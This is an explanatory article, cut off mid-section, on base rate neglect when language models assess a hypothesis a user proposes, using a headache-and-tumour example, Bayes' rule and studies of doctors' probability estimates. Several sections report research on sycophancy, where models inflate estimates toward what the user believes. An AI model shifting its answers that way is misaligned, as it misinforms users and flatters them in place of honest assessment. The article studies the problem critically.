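# Base rate neglect when language models evaluate a hypothesis supplied by the user

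## What is a base rate, and what does neglecting one mean?

A person who has had a headache for two weeks asks a chatbot whether it could be a brain tumour. Like many questions put to language models, this one already contains a hypothesis. A sound answer depends on how common brain tumours are among people with headaches like this one, how well the symptoms fit a tumour, and how well they fit migraine, eye strain and other possible causes. Base rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common an explanation is. Psychologists have documented this error in people since the 1970s. Researchers now test whether language models make it too, and whether it gets worse when the user names the explanation first.

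The base rate of a hypothesis is its probability in the relevant group before anyone considers the evidence about a particular case. Statisticians also call it the prior probability, and doctors call it the pretest probability. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, gives the example of primary open-angle glaucoma, which affects about 2.5 percent of people over 40 in south India. A patient of that age who walks into a general eye clinic there has about a 2.5 percent chance of having it before the doctor asks any questions.

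### Bayes' rule in odds form

Evidence moves the base rate up or down. The result is the posterior probability (posttest probability in medicine), meaning how probable the hypothesis is once the evidence is taken into account. The size of the move depends on the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects the three quantities, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is so divided by the probability that it is not, which makes 80 percent the same as odds of 4 to 1. Then:

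posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the posterior odds by one plus the posterior odds turns them back into a probability.

As an illustration, suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who see a doctor with this kind of headache have a brain tumour. Suppose also that the user says the pain is worst on waking, and that this is five times as common among headache patients with a tumour as among those without one. The prior odds of a tumour are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 5 gives 5 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.5 percent. The detail makes a tumour roughly five times as likely, but about 199 out of 200 such people still do not have one.

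The same calculation is easier to follow as a count of people. Of 100,000 patients with this kind of headache, 100 have a tumour and 99,900 do not. Suppose the pain is worst on waking for half of the patients with tumours and a tenth of the others, which keeps the likelihood ratio at 5. Then 10,040 patients have pain that is worst on waking, 50 with tumours and 9,990 without. Most of this group have no tumour because there were so many more patients without tumours to begin with.

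A weaker finding can matter far more when the base rate is higher. *Bayes at the Bedside* (Zettl and Hecker, 2026) describes a blood marker for disease activity in multiple sclerosis with a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. For an illustrative patient whose symptoms already suggest a relapse, a raised marker increases the probability from a pretest value of 30 percent to about 54 percent.

The 1 in 1,000 is close to a real figure. *The usefulness of symptoms alone or combined for general practitioners* (Ozawa, Brennan and colleagues, 2019) compared the British primary care records of 8,184 adults who had brain tumours with those of 28,110 who did not. Patients whose only neurological symptom was a headache had about a 0.1 percent probability of a tumour. In the general population, doctors find about 25 new primary brain tumours per 100,000 people each year.

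Which of these numbers is the base rate depends on what evidence remains to be weighed. The headache is already factored into the 0.1 percent, so multiplying that figure by the likelihood ratio for headache, which was 5.7 in the same data, counts the headache twice. The worked example therefore needed a further detail, the pain on waking, to update the 0.1 percent.

A low base rate also doesn't justify dismissing the question. When a headache came with cognitive symptoms such as confusion or trouble concentrating, Ozawa and colleagues found a likelihood ratio of 205 and a probability of 7.2 percent, or about 1 in 14. Only four of the control patients had that combination, so the ratio is imprecise, but evidence of roughly that strength makes a remote possibility likely enough that a doctor has to investigate it.

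### What neglect does to the sum

Base rate neglect means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires. The extreme case is ignoring the base rate entirely, which is equivalent to assuming prior odds of 1 to 1. In the headache example, the likelihood ratio of 5 then gives posterior odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of 83 percent, when the correct answer is 0.5 percent.

UNSW's teaching page *Probability and Base Rate Neglect* gives an equivalent calculation for breast cancer screening. If 1 percent of women have the disease and the test is right 90 percent of the time, then testing 1,000 women produces 9 true positives and 99 false positives. A woman who tests positive therefore has about an 8 percent chance of having the disease. Leaving out the base rate would put her chance at 90 percent.

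Neglect usually comes in degrees. One way to write this is to raise the prior odds to a power *w* before multiplying:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^*w* × likelihood ratio

The base rate gets its full weight when *w* is 1 and none when *w* is 0. With *w* at one half, the headache calculation gives about 14 percent, which sounds more moderate than 83 percent but is still nearly thirty times too high.

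Someone who ignores base rates also gives the same answer to people who should get very different ones. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, imagines two men with the same positive blood test for prostate cancer. One is 80 years old, with an assumed pretest probability of 80 percent, and the other is 25, with an assumed 0.5 percent. The test is equally good for both. After the positive result, the older man's probability of having cancer is about 97 percent and the younger man's is under 5 percent. Someone who ignored the base rate would tell both men that their probability is 91 percent.

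The mistake is tempting because it is easier to judge whether a hypothesis fits the evidence than how likely it is. For example, a headache fits a brain tumour well. *Verbal fluency as a quick and simple tool*, a study of how doctors might decide which patients to refer, reports that over half of adults with brain tumours have a headache at diagnosis. But headache also features in 4.4 percent of all primary care consultations, and nearly all of those patients have no tumour.

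### Four ways to reach the same wrong answer

Suppose the chatbot tells the headache user that the chance of a tumour is about 40 percent. This is far too high, but the figure alone doesn't show what went wrong. Base rate neglect could have caused the error, but so could anchoring, confirmation bias or sycophancy, and people often use these terms too loosely to distinguish them.

A model showing **base rate neglect** might have the figure of 1 in 1,000 in its prompt but give it little weight, basing its answer mostly on how well the waking pain fits a tumour. A single answer cannot establish this, because there is another possible explanation. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) points out that an estimate that is too strong could come from underweighting the prior (here the base rate) or from overweighting the evidence. People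 also underweight evidence, an error called conservatism. To test for base rate neglect, one can change the base rate, keep the evidence fixed and measure how far the answer moves.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested language models this way. In one set of problems, a test catches 90 percent of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the rest. The correct answers are 8.3, 50 and 79.4 percent for base rates of 1, 10 and 30 percent. A correct reasoner's answers rise one for one with the base rate when both are expressed in log odds, so the slope, which is *w* in the formula above, is 1. A slope near 0 means that the base rate hardly affects the answers. A model that only overrated the evidence by a constant factor would still have a slope of 1, but its answers would all be too high, so the slope has to be interpreted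 alongside the size of the errors.

**Anchoring** means keeping a judgment too close to a value or idea encountered early, whether or not it is relevant. For example, a user might mention being fortieth in the clinic's telephone queue, and the model's estimate might then settle near 40. Irrelevant numbers in a prompt do shift language models' judgments, as *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes. This kind of anchoring can be checked by changing the number and keeping everything else the same. In Jhang's version, the model estimates a quantity after seeing a number from an unrelated random generator, which is either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The model is anchoring if its estimates follow the random number. Anchoring is harder to judge when the anchor is relevant, because a competent doctor's first diagnosis,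 for example, deserves some weight. In such cases, the test is whether the estimate moves as far as later evidence warrants.

*CoBRA* (2025), a project that builds cognitive biases into simulated people, defines **confirmation bias** as a tendency to seek, interpret and recall information in ways that confirm an existing belief. A model with this bias might ask the headache user about vomiting and blurred vision, never ask about lost sleep or daily painkillers, and take a vague "sometimes" as a yes. Its final estimate could still follow correctly from the evidence it collected. A reader can detect the bias by checking whether any of the answers to its questions could have counted against a tumour.

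In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied that question using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2-4-6, and tries to find the hidden rule behind them by proposing other triples and being told whether they follow it. Suppose the player guesses "even numbers going up by two" and the real rule is "any rising numbers". If the player proposes 8-10-12, the answer is yes, but that doesn't reveal the mistake because the triple fits both rules. A yes to 1-2-3 shows that the guess is wrong, because that triple doesn't fit it. Jhaveri and colleagues count how often a model proposes triples that contradict its current guess compared with triples that fit it. They acknowledge a known weakness of this measure, which is that a triple that fits the guess can also refute it when the real rule is narrower than the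 guess. They keep Wason's measure because the hidden rules in their puzzles are generally broad.

**Sycophancy** is a model shifting towards what the user believes or wants by more than the evidence warrants. Here the chatbot might first answer "well under 1 percent", hear the user reply "I'm sure it's a tumour", and raise its estimate to 40 with no new symptom to go on. To detect it, researchers keep the claim the same and change who makes it. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask for a probability in three versions of a prompt: with nobody's opinion in it, with an unnamed third party predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. The third party's view provides a control for whatever information an opinion carries, and any extra shift when the user holds the view counts as sycophancy. (How much a user's suspicion deserves to count as evidence is a question of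 its own.)

A sycophantic model may not be trying to please. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that the four leading models they tested also adopted false answers that the prompt attributed to other sources. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert, far more often than the user. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference. The term "sycophancy" is therefore safer as a name for the size and direction of the shift than as a claim about its cause.

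These errors can occur together, but the headache case offers a way to distinguish them. If the model still estimates 40 percent when nobody in the prompt suspects a tumour, sycophancy cannot fully explain the error. If the estimate falls to half a percent, the model was already able to use the base rate.

### Where a model's probabilities come from

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. That writing includes medical statistics, worked sums and phrases like "one in a thousand", so the model can produce a percentage the same way it produces any other words. In a later stage called post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions and behave well, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

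*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) traces the concept of sycophancy to work that blamed the behaviour on training with human ratings. A model trained this way learns to win approval, and raters do not always approve of the true answer.

A percentage that a model states differs from the probabilities it computes for each possible next word, which describe text. The word "tumour" may be a very likely continuation of a conversation about headaches, but that is little evidence that the user has one. The stated percentage also need not match anything inside the model. Atwell and colleagues treat it as a commitment that the model makes in its output, which observers can check for consistency. They also cite evidence that such statements can be calibrated, meaning that events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time.

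### Three different tasks

"Can a language model handle base rates?" is really three questions, because a model can face three different tasks.

The simplest case is applying a base rate that the prompt states. In Jhang's problems, for example, the prompt gives every number and the model has to combine them.

The headache user states no base rate, so the model has to choose the right group and recall a suitable figure for it. People in general, people with headaches, and people with both headaches and confusion all have different rates. A model that is good at the arithmetic may not be good at this. Howe and colleagues found that human participants neglected the base rate less when it was stated than when they had to infer it.

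Another task is keeping to an estimate after the user names a hypothesis. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) isolates this task with simulated consultations. A model reads a case and ranks the five most likely diagnoses, then a simulated patient insists on a particular condition for three turns without adding any symptoms. Two control patients name no condition. One asks a neutral follow-up question, and the other expresses mild doubt. Comparing the model's responses to these patients helps separate the effect of naming a disease from a general tendency to change answers under pressure.

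This last task is harder to observe with the headache user, because the word "tumour" is in the opening message and the model has no earlier estimate to keep or abandon. To find out how the word affected the model's estimate, a researcher has to run a second conversation with the same symptoms but no suggested diagnosis, and compare the two.

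## How far should a user's suggestion move the estimate?

Comparing a conversation in which the user names a tumour with one in which they don't shows how far the mention moved the model's estimate, but not how far it should have. Asking about a tumour can't cause one, but it can be slight evidence of one, because people usually have reasons for asking. The headache user may have left out a week of double vision, a parent who died of a brain tumour, or a worrying remark from an optician.

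### The question as evidence

Under Bayes' rule, a question counts like any other finding. Its likelihood ratio is the rate at which people with the disease ask about it, divided by the rate among people without it:

likelihood ratio of the question = P(names the disease | has it) ÷ P(names the disease | does not have it)

With the pain on waking taken into account, the headache user's odds of a tumour were 5 to 999. If people with tumours ask about tumours three times as often as people without, the user's question raises the odds to 15 to 999. That is a probability of about 1.5 percent, so more than 98 out of 100 such users still have no tumour.

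Both rates in the likelihood ratio have to come from people who have already reported the same symptoms. If the user searched for "headache worse in the morning" and read about tumours, their question about a tumour mostly repeats a symptom the model has already counted, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Insisting on a tumour for a third time adds very little for the same reason.

The 3 is invented, but researchers have measured similar ratios for other illnesses. *Does this woman have an acute uncomplicated urinary tract infection?* (2002), a review of diagnostic studies, reports one study in which self-diagnosis by women with recurrent infections had a likelihood ratio of 4.0. A ratio of 4 raises a probability of 50 percent, roughly the review's figure for women who see a clinician with at least one symptom, to 80 percent. It would raise the headache user's probability to only about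 2 percent. The women in the study also had an advantage, because they knew from earlier infections what the disease felt like.

A parent's concern can be even stronger evidence. *Systematic review and validation of prediction rules for identifying children with serious infections* (Thompson, Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2012) reports a likelihood ratio of 14 for a parent's concern that an illness is different from the child's previous ones. The figure comes from a single study in a setting where serious infection was rare, and the clinical signs from that study were weaker evidence where it was more common. According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, parental concern was absent in 46.4 percent of serious infections. The ratio is still high because few parents of less seriously ill children report this concern, about 4 in 100 if both figures describe the same children.

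A doctor's unease is not always stronger evidence than a patient's. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* of GPs' gut feelings found that a sense of alarm had a likelihood ratio of 2.8 for cancer or another serious disease diagnosed within two months. GPs had this feeling for 59 percent of the patients who received such a diagnosis and 21 percent of the rest.

People's suspicions also depend on what they have read. *Experience of Lyme disease and preferences for precautions*, a survey of British patients, found that the odds of suspecting Lyme disease before seeing a GP were about four times as high for patients who had realised a tick had bitten them. The odds also rose with how much the patient knew about ticks and the disease. Only the bite is evidence of Lyme disease, but a model given just the words "could this be Lyme?" has no information about whether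 a bite or prior knowledge prompted them.

### Working backwards from the answer

The same arithmetic can measure how much weight a model gave the suggestion:

implied ratio = odds after the user names the disease ÷ odds before

Suppose the model tells the headache user that the chance of a tumour is 30 percent, which is odds of about 0.43. The correct odds before the question were about 0.005, so the model has treated the question as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 86. That is about twice the ratio for a seizure in the British records that Ozawa and colleagues analysed, where a seizure had a likelihood ratio of 41 for a brain tumour and weakness had one of 39. The comparison is rough because their comparison group was not limited to headache patients.

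The ratio also can't exceed 1 divided by the share of tumour-free people who ask about a tumour, because at most everyone with a tumour asks. A ratio of 86 is possible only if no more than about 1.2 percent of people with this kind of headache and no tumour ask about one, which seems implausibly low for a disease as widely feared as brain cancer. If 5 percent of them ask, the ratio can't be higher than 20.

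A large likelihood ratio makes sense when hardly anyone without the disease would send the same message, such as "The radiologist found a mass." Naming an obscure disease can also justify a large ratio. Someone who asks whether their clumsiness could be Huntington's disease, which is inherited, may well have an affected parent. In both cases, an underlying fact makes the suggestion strong evidence, so the model should ask what made the user think of the disease and weigh the answer instead of guessing at the reason.

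The implied ratio also depends on which starting odds are used. The figure of 86 uses the correct ones. If the model had already estimated a 10 percent chance of a tumour when nobody mentioned one, the suggestion raised its odds only from 0.11 to 0.43, an implied ratio of about 3.9. In that case, the model responded reasonably to the suggestion but started from a base rate that was far too high.

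Too large a ratio can also mislead the user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user who shares a hypothesis with a chatbot and receives examples that the chatbot chose by assuming the hypothesis is true. A user who treats these examples as independent evidence becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. Even a perfect Bayesian with no confirmation bias makes this mistake if they are wrong about where the examples came from. Likewise, the headache user who is told "30 percent" may take it for a second opinion when it mostly reflects their own worry.

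### Measuring the shift against Bayes' rule

Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for most suggestions. Atwell and colleagues get around this in BASIL by checking a model's answers against each other. They ask the model for the probability of an outcome X, the probability of X given some evidence E, and the probability of E both if X is true and if it is false. (They also ask for the probability of E by itself, but calculate it from the other answers.) Bayes' rule then gives the posterior that the model ought to have stated:

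P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) ÷ [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

The gap between this figure and the stated posterior is the model's Bayesian error. The method doesn't need a correct answer, so it works even for moral judgments, which were one of the three tasks. The other two were predicting how a conversation would end and judging whether an action would be acceptable in a given country.

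The model states its posterior with no opinion in the prompt (the abstract condition), with a third party's opinion, and with the user's opinion. Atwell and colleagues report the shifts between conditions in log odds, and the exponential of a shift is an implied ratio. The table lists these ratios for the six models they tested without extra training, when each model gave a single direct estimate.

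| Model | User's opinion compared with no opinion | User's opinion compared with a third party's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Every model shifted more when the user held the opinion than when a third party did, and the differences were statistically significant. For GPT-4o mini, though, a third party's opinion was enough to produce most of the shift. The two small Llama models hardly responded to a third party's opinion.

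All of these ratios are far below 86. But they are averages over tasks unrelated to diagnosis, and they depend on how the researchers asked. When Atwell and colleagues sampled five estimates per question instead of one, the smallest Llama's ratio fell from 3.2 to about 1.7. In a small test on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, changing "I think" to "I am pretty sure" raised the ratio from about 1.6 to 3.0. A confident user's suggestion may deserve some extra weight, but the test doesn't establish how much.

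The results on Bayesian error, the gap between a model's stated posterior and the coherent one, are harder to interpret because the averages combine two opposite effects. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the typical error ranged from about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral. Adding the user's opinion changed the typical error by between -3 and +6 points. Where a model had already over-updated, meaning that its posterior was above the coherent one, the opinion increased the error by 3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 21 for the larger Llama. Where a model had under-updated, the opinion reduced the error by 9 to 36 points across the six models. Atwell and colleagues describe these improvements as being right for the wrong reason.

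The direction of the effect is not very informative because it largely follows from how the cases were sorted. Raising an estimate that is already too high must increase the error, while raising one that is too low reduces the error unless the estimate overshoots. The size of the changes is more informative, as is the warning that an average near zero can hide large errors in both directions.

### What a coherent model can still get wrong

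A model can score perfectly on this test and still be badly wrong. Suppose it believes that 20 percent of people with this kind of headache have a brain tumour, and that pain on waking is five times as common in those with a tumour as in those without. When a patient reports pain on waking, the model raises the odds of a tumour from 1:4 to 5:4 and reports a probability of 56 percent. Its Bayesian error is zero, but the correct answer is 0.5 percent. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that their test concerns how beliefs change, whether or not the beliefs are correct.

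They offer a correction for cases where real frequencies are available. It adjusts the prior to match those frequencies, then multiplies the posterior odds by the same factor as the prior odds. Replacing the model's prior odds of 1 to 4 with the correct 1 to 999 brings the posterior odds of 5 to 4 down to 5 to 999, which is the right answer. But the correction needs the true base rate, the very thing the model lacked. (They also train models to update more coherently, which is a separate remedy.)

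A second difficulty is that Atwell and colleagues' formula for the coherent posterior has no term for the user's opinion, although they accept that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence. The formula would therefore count a model as wrong if it gave the headache user's question its proper ratio of 3. One could fix this by also asking the model how often people with and without the disease would name it, and including the ratio of those two rates in the calculation.

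The third-party control has a similar limit. It works well when the user knows no more than a stranger would, as when both are guessing how somebody else's negotiation will end. But a patient knows more than a stranger about their own body, so a model can reasonably give "I think it's a tumour" somewhat more weight than "Daniel thinks it's a tumour". BASIL would count all of that extra weight as sycophancy.

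*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using 349 claims about the world on which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and by discarding prompts that contain new evidence. AI judges estimate how strongly each user seems to believe the claim and how strongly the model's reply supports it. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's support on the user's belief, with both measured in log odds. A score of 20 means that the reply's support shifts about a fifth as much as the user's belief. The right score on these questions is close to zero, because the user's belief is unlikely to give the model new information.

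In August 2026, the leading models' scores in ordinary conversation ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 16. The sceptical users' apparent belief averaged 19 percent and the credulous users' 78 percent. Replacing a sceptical user with a credulous one roughly doubles the odds expressed in GLM-5.2's replies and barely changes those in Claude Fable 5's. All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. A suggestion can also do harm by ruling a disease out. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who asserts that a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge.

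A low score isn't proof of good judgment because, as Botas and colleagues point out, a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs would do well on their test and might also ignore real evidence. Shapira and colleagues found signs of that trade-off. On their factual questions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27 and 98 percent, and half of the suggestions were corrections of a wrong answer. Opus 5 was harder to mislead and also much harder to correct. Shapira and colleagues don't say how much weight a user's claim should get in general, because that depends on the stakes and the system's intended role, but they argue for judging an update by the support available at the time. By that standard, a later tumour diagnosis wouldn't make 30 percent the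 right answer to the headache user's question.

### Which group does the user belong to?

All of these calculations need a starting figure, and the headache user belongs to many groups with different base rates. Ozawa and colleagues cite an earlier study of headaches in primary care in which the risk of a brain tumour was 0.08 percent for patients under 50 and 0.28 percent for older patients. Multiplying both figures by 5 for the waking pain and 3 for the question gives about 1.2 percent for the younger patient and 4 percent for the older one.

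Even that assumes the evidence is equally strong at every age. Ozawa and colleagues found that headache separated patients with tumours from other patients better below the age of 60 than above 70, perhaps because older people more often have other conditions that could explain their symptoms. GPs also hardly ever recorded early morning headache in these data, so the ratio of 5 for waking pain is only an illustration.

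Referral changes the group of patients again. *Direct access CT for suspicion of brain tumour* (Zienius, Chak-Lam and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,938 scans that GPs in south-east Scotland had requested for patients they didn't consider urgent. Forty-two of the patients, or 1.4 percent, had a significant tumour. *Why do GPs with a special interest in headache investigate headache presentations* followed 895 headache patients who had already been referred once. Scans found something in 1.7 percent of them, though not always a tumour, and the finding was clearly relevant to the headache in only five patients.

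Multiplying the 1.4 percent by 15 would count some of the evidence twice, because the GPs chose those patients for their symptoms. The user's question can also be counted twice. If the reference group is "people who ask a chatbot whether their headache is a tumour", asking already defines the group, so it can't also count as further evidence.

Medical records don't supply a figure for chatbot users, because they cover only people who went to a doctor. Chatbot users might include people with milder headaches that never seemed worth an appointment, as well as people who have seen three doctors and are still worried. Rates also vary by region, particularly for infections like Lyme disease that depend on where the ticks are. A model can't resolve all these differences, but it can say which group its number describes. If it says "about 1 in 1,000 people who see a GP with a headache and no other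 neurological symptoms", the user can compare that group with their own situation.

### Worth a test without being probable

A tumour at 1.5 percent is improbable, and a doctor might still order a scan. Whether to act depends on the probability and on what each mistake would cost. In a simple version of the decision, a test is worth doing when

odds of the disease > cost of a needless test ÷ benefit of finding the disease

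At odds of 15 to 999, a scan is worthwhile if finding a tumour is worth more than about 67 times the cost of scanning somebody who doesn't have one. Before the user's question, the odds were 5 to 999 and the threshold was about 200 times the cost. A suggestion can therefore change whether a scan is worthwhile even if the disease remains unlikely.

British referral guidance distinguishes between probabilities this low. Zienius and colleagues describe a scheme by the GP David Kernick and colleagues that sorts symptoms by tumour risk into red flags (at least 1 percent), orange flags (0.1 to 1 percent) and yellow flags (below 0.1 percent but above the population rate). By probability alone, the headache user's question would move them from orange to red. Yet only about 3 percent of the red-flag patients in the Scottish data had a significant tumour.

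Scanning everyone who worries also has drawbacks. In the same data, 19 percent of scans showed something other than a tumour, and GPs who reviewed those results thought about a third called for more imaging or a specialist. The threshold for scanning is partly a policy choice. The 2005 guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, listed several kinds of headache that called for urgent referral. The 2015 version recommended a rapid MRI scan for progressive loss of neurological function and gave no guidance on headache.

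A model's reply should keep the probability separate from the advice about seeing a doctor. It can state that a tumour is unlikely, give the figure, and then name the symptoms, such as a seizure or new confusion, that would make an urgent appointment sensible. It shouldn't raise the probability to 30 percent to get the user to a doctor, because that misinforms them about everything else that depends on the number. How the risk is framed may matter especially for anxious users. *Why Reassurance Fails in Patients with Unexplained Symptoms* found that people who overestimated the likelihood of medical explanations tended to have more health anxiety, although the correlation was modest (0.26) and doesn't show which caused which.

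## What do doctors do with base rates and suggested diagnoses?

Doctors also get questions like the headache user's. Patients arrive suspecting a particular disease, and a referral letter or triage note often names one before the doctor has heard the patient's story. For about fifty years, psychologists have studied how people, including doctors, handle base rates and suggestions. Researchers now use many of the same test problems and study designs with language models.

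### The classic experiments

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described base rate neglect in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). Their participants read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and a second group was told 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The average estimate was 50 percent in the first group and 55 percent in the second.

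The correct estimate for any one sketch depends on how much better it fits engineers than lawyers, which nobody knows exactly, but Bayes' rule determines how much the two groups' estimates should differ. Odds of 70 to 30 are 5.4 times odds of 30 to 70, so the posterior odds should also differ by a factor of 5.4. The odds implied by the groups' average estimates differ by a factor of only 1.2. That corresponds to a base-rate weight *w* of roughly 0.12, when it should be 1.

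Participants without a sketch used the base rates correctly and answered 30 or 70 percent. When the sketch contained nothing relevant to the person's profession, they answered about 50 percent. So they understood the base rates but ignored them when given an uninformative description.

In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals to estimate the chance that a person with a positive test result has a disease, knowing nothing about the person's symptoms. The disease had a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, and the test had a false positive rate of 5 percent. Assuming that the test catches every true case, 1,000 people produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 1 in 51, or 2 percent. Eleven of the 60 (18 percent) got it right. The most common answer,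 given by 27 of them, was 95 percent.

Leaving out the base rate gives 95 percent, because the likelihood ratio is 20 (100 percent divided by 5 percent) and odds of 20 to 1 are a probability of 95 percent. But a person can also arrive at 95 percent by subtracting 5 from 100, if they believe that a 5 percent false positive rate means that 5 percent of positive results are wrong. A reminder about base rates might not correct that misreading of the question.

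The result was similar forty years later. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them doctors, nearly the same question in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. Their version stated that the test catches every true case, which the original had left out. The median answer was still 95 percent.

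### Wrong starting points and overrated tests

In the more useful part of the survey, practitioners read a short, realistic case, estimated the probability of a disease, and then estimated it again for a positive and a negative test result. An expert panel worked out the reference answers from published research. Morgan and colleagues also calculated the likelihood ratio that each practitioner's estimates implied for the test, using the same method as for a user's suggestion. The table gives the practitioners' median, followed by the figure from the evidence in parentheses.

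| Disease and test | Before the test, % | After a positive result, % | Likelihood ratio of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80 (25–42) | 95 (46–65) | 4.8 (2.6) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5 (0.2–0.3) | 50 (3–9) | 44 (13–33) |
| Cardiac ischaemia, exercise stress test | 10 (1–4.4) | 70 (2–11) | 21 (2.0–2.7) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20 (0–1) | 80 (0–8.3) | 9.0 (9.0) |

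Every probability estimate in the table is too high, but for different reasons. For the mammogram, the practitioners' median estimate was that 5 percent of such women had breast cancer, which is around twenty times too high. Applying the correct likelihood ratio to that base rate gives a probability between 41 and 63 percent after a positive result. The practitioners' median answer was 50 percent, about what Bayes' rule gives for the base rate they believed in.

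For the stress test, however, practitioners gave the result far too much weight. Their starting estimate of 10 percent was already high, and the correct likelihood ratio would have raised it to about 20 percent, but they said 70. Only the abstract question, which stated a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, comes close to base rate neglect in the strict sense.

Practitioners also gave negative test results too little weight. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of cancer to between a twentieth and a quarter of what they were, but the median estimate stayed at 5 percent. A negative X-ray lowered the median estimate for pneumonia to 50 percent, but 72.5 percent of practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics.

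These numbers may not closely reflect practice. Practitioners' remarks during the survey suggested to Morgan and colleagues that many practitioners don't think in probabilities, so a "5 percent" may mean little more than "unlikely". The urinary case also depends partly on a definition, because bacteria in the urine of a patient without symptoms don't count as an infection. Still, 71 percent of practitioners would have treated that patient with antibiotics after a positive culture, so the overestimate extended to their treatment choices.

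The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) adapted the scenarios for 414 family doctors in Istanbul. Their median estimate for cervical cancer was 5 percent before screening, against a reference figure of 0.01 percent, and 50 percent after a positive smear test, against 0.14 percent. The doctors did best on COVID-19 after a positive test, answering 99 percent against a reference figure of 95 percent. Even people who ignore base rates would be expected to do well on this question, because about 50 percent of patients like the one in the scenario had the disease before the test result was considered, and leaving out prior odds of 1 to 1 doesn't change the answer. On the abstract question, the Turkish doctors' median was again 95 percent.

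### Is it the doctors or the question?

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued that the wording of the problems causes much of the error. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), they gave students 15 problems like the mammogram one, either in percentages or in natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single imagined population. In the count version, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. To find the share of women with a positive mammogram who have cancer, the reader only has to divide 8 by 103 (8 + 95). The share of answers that followed Bayes' rule rose from 16 percent with percentages to 46 percent with counts.

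Counts help because they already include the base rate. There are only 8 true positives because only 10 of the women had cancer. A statement like "80 percent of women with cancer test positive" is the same whether cancer is common or rare, so the reader has to account for the base rate separately. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer later tried both formats on 48 doctors and found a similar improvement, from 10 percent correct answers with percentages to 46 percent with counts.

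More than half of the answers were still wrong, and using counts only helps if the numbers are right. A doctor who thinks that 50 of every 1,000 symptom-free women in their forties have breast cancer will overestimate a patient's risk and frighten her, even after doing the division correctly.

Jonathan Koehler went further in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996), arguing that psychologists had exaggerated the error. He pointed out that people in these experiments nearly always use the base rate to some extent, and that even in the experiment about engineers and lawyers, their answers differed slightly in the right direction. People use the base rate more when they have learned it from experience, when the problem is about frequencies, and when it tells them more than the description does.

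He also doubted that the laboratory problems have one right answer. A base rate is the correct prior only if the person in the problem is a random member of the group, and doctors rarely test people at random. A doctor reading the Harvard question might reasonably assume that somebody had a reason to order the test, which would make the disease more likely than 1 in 1,000.

Koehler's point can account for an answer of 10 or 20 percent, but not for 95 percent, the most common answer. With a likelihood ratio of 20, correct reasoning gives 95 percent only if the prior probability is about 49 percent. The doctor would have to assume that nearly half of the people who take the test have a disease that affects one person in a thousand, even though the question specifies that the doctor knows nothing about symptoms.

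His argument matters more for how to score an experiment. If the right prior is open to dispute, comparing one answer with one textbook figure proves little. It is fairer to vary the base rate and measure how much people's answers change. In such tests, people do respond to base rates, but much less than they should when the base rate is given as a bare statistic next to a vivid description.

### When a colleague names the diagnosis

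In all of these problems, the evidence is a description or a test result. A suggested diagnosis is a different kind of evidence because it is someone else's conclusion and may rest on facts the doctor already has.

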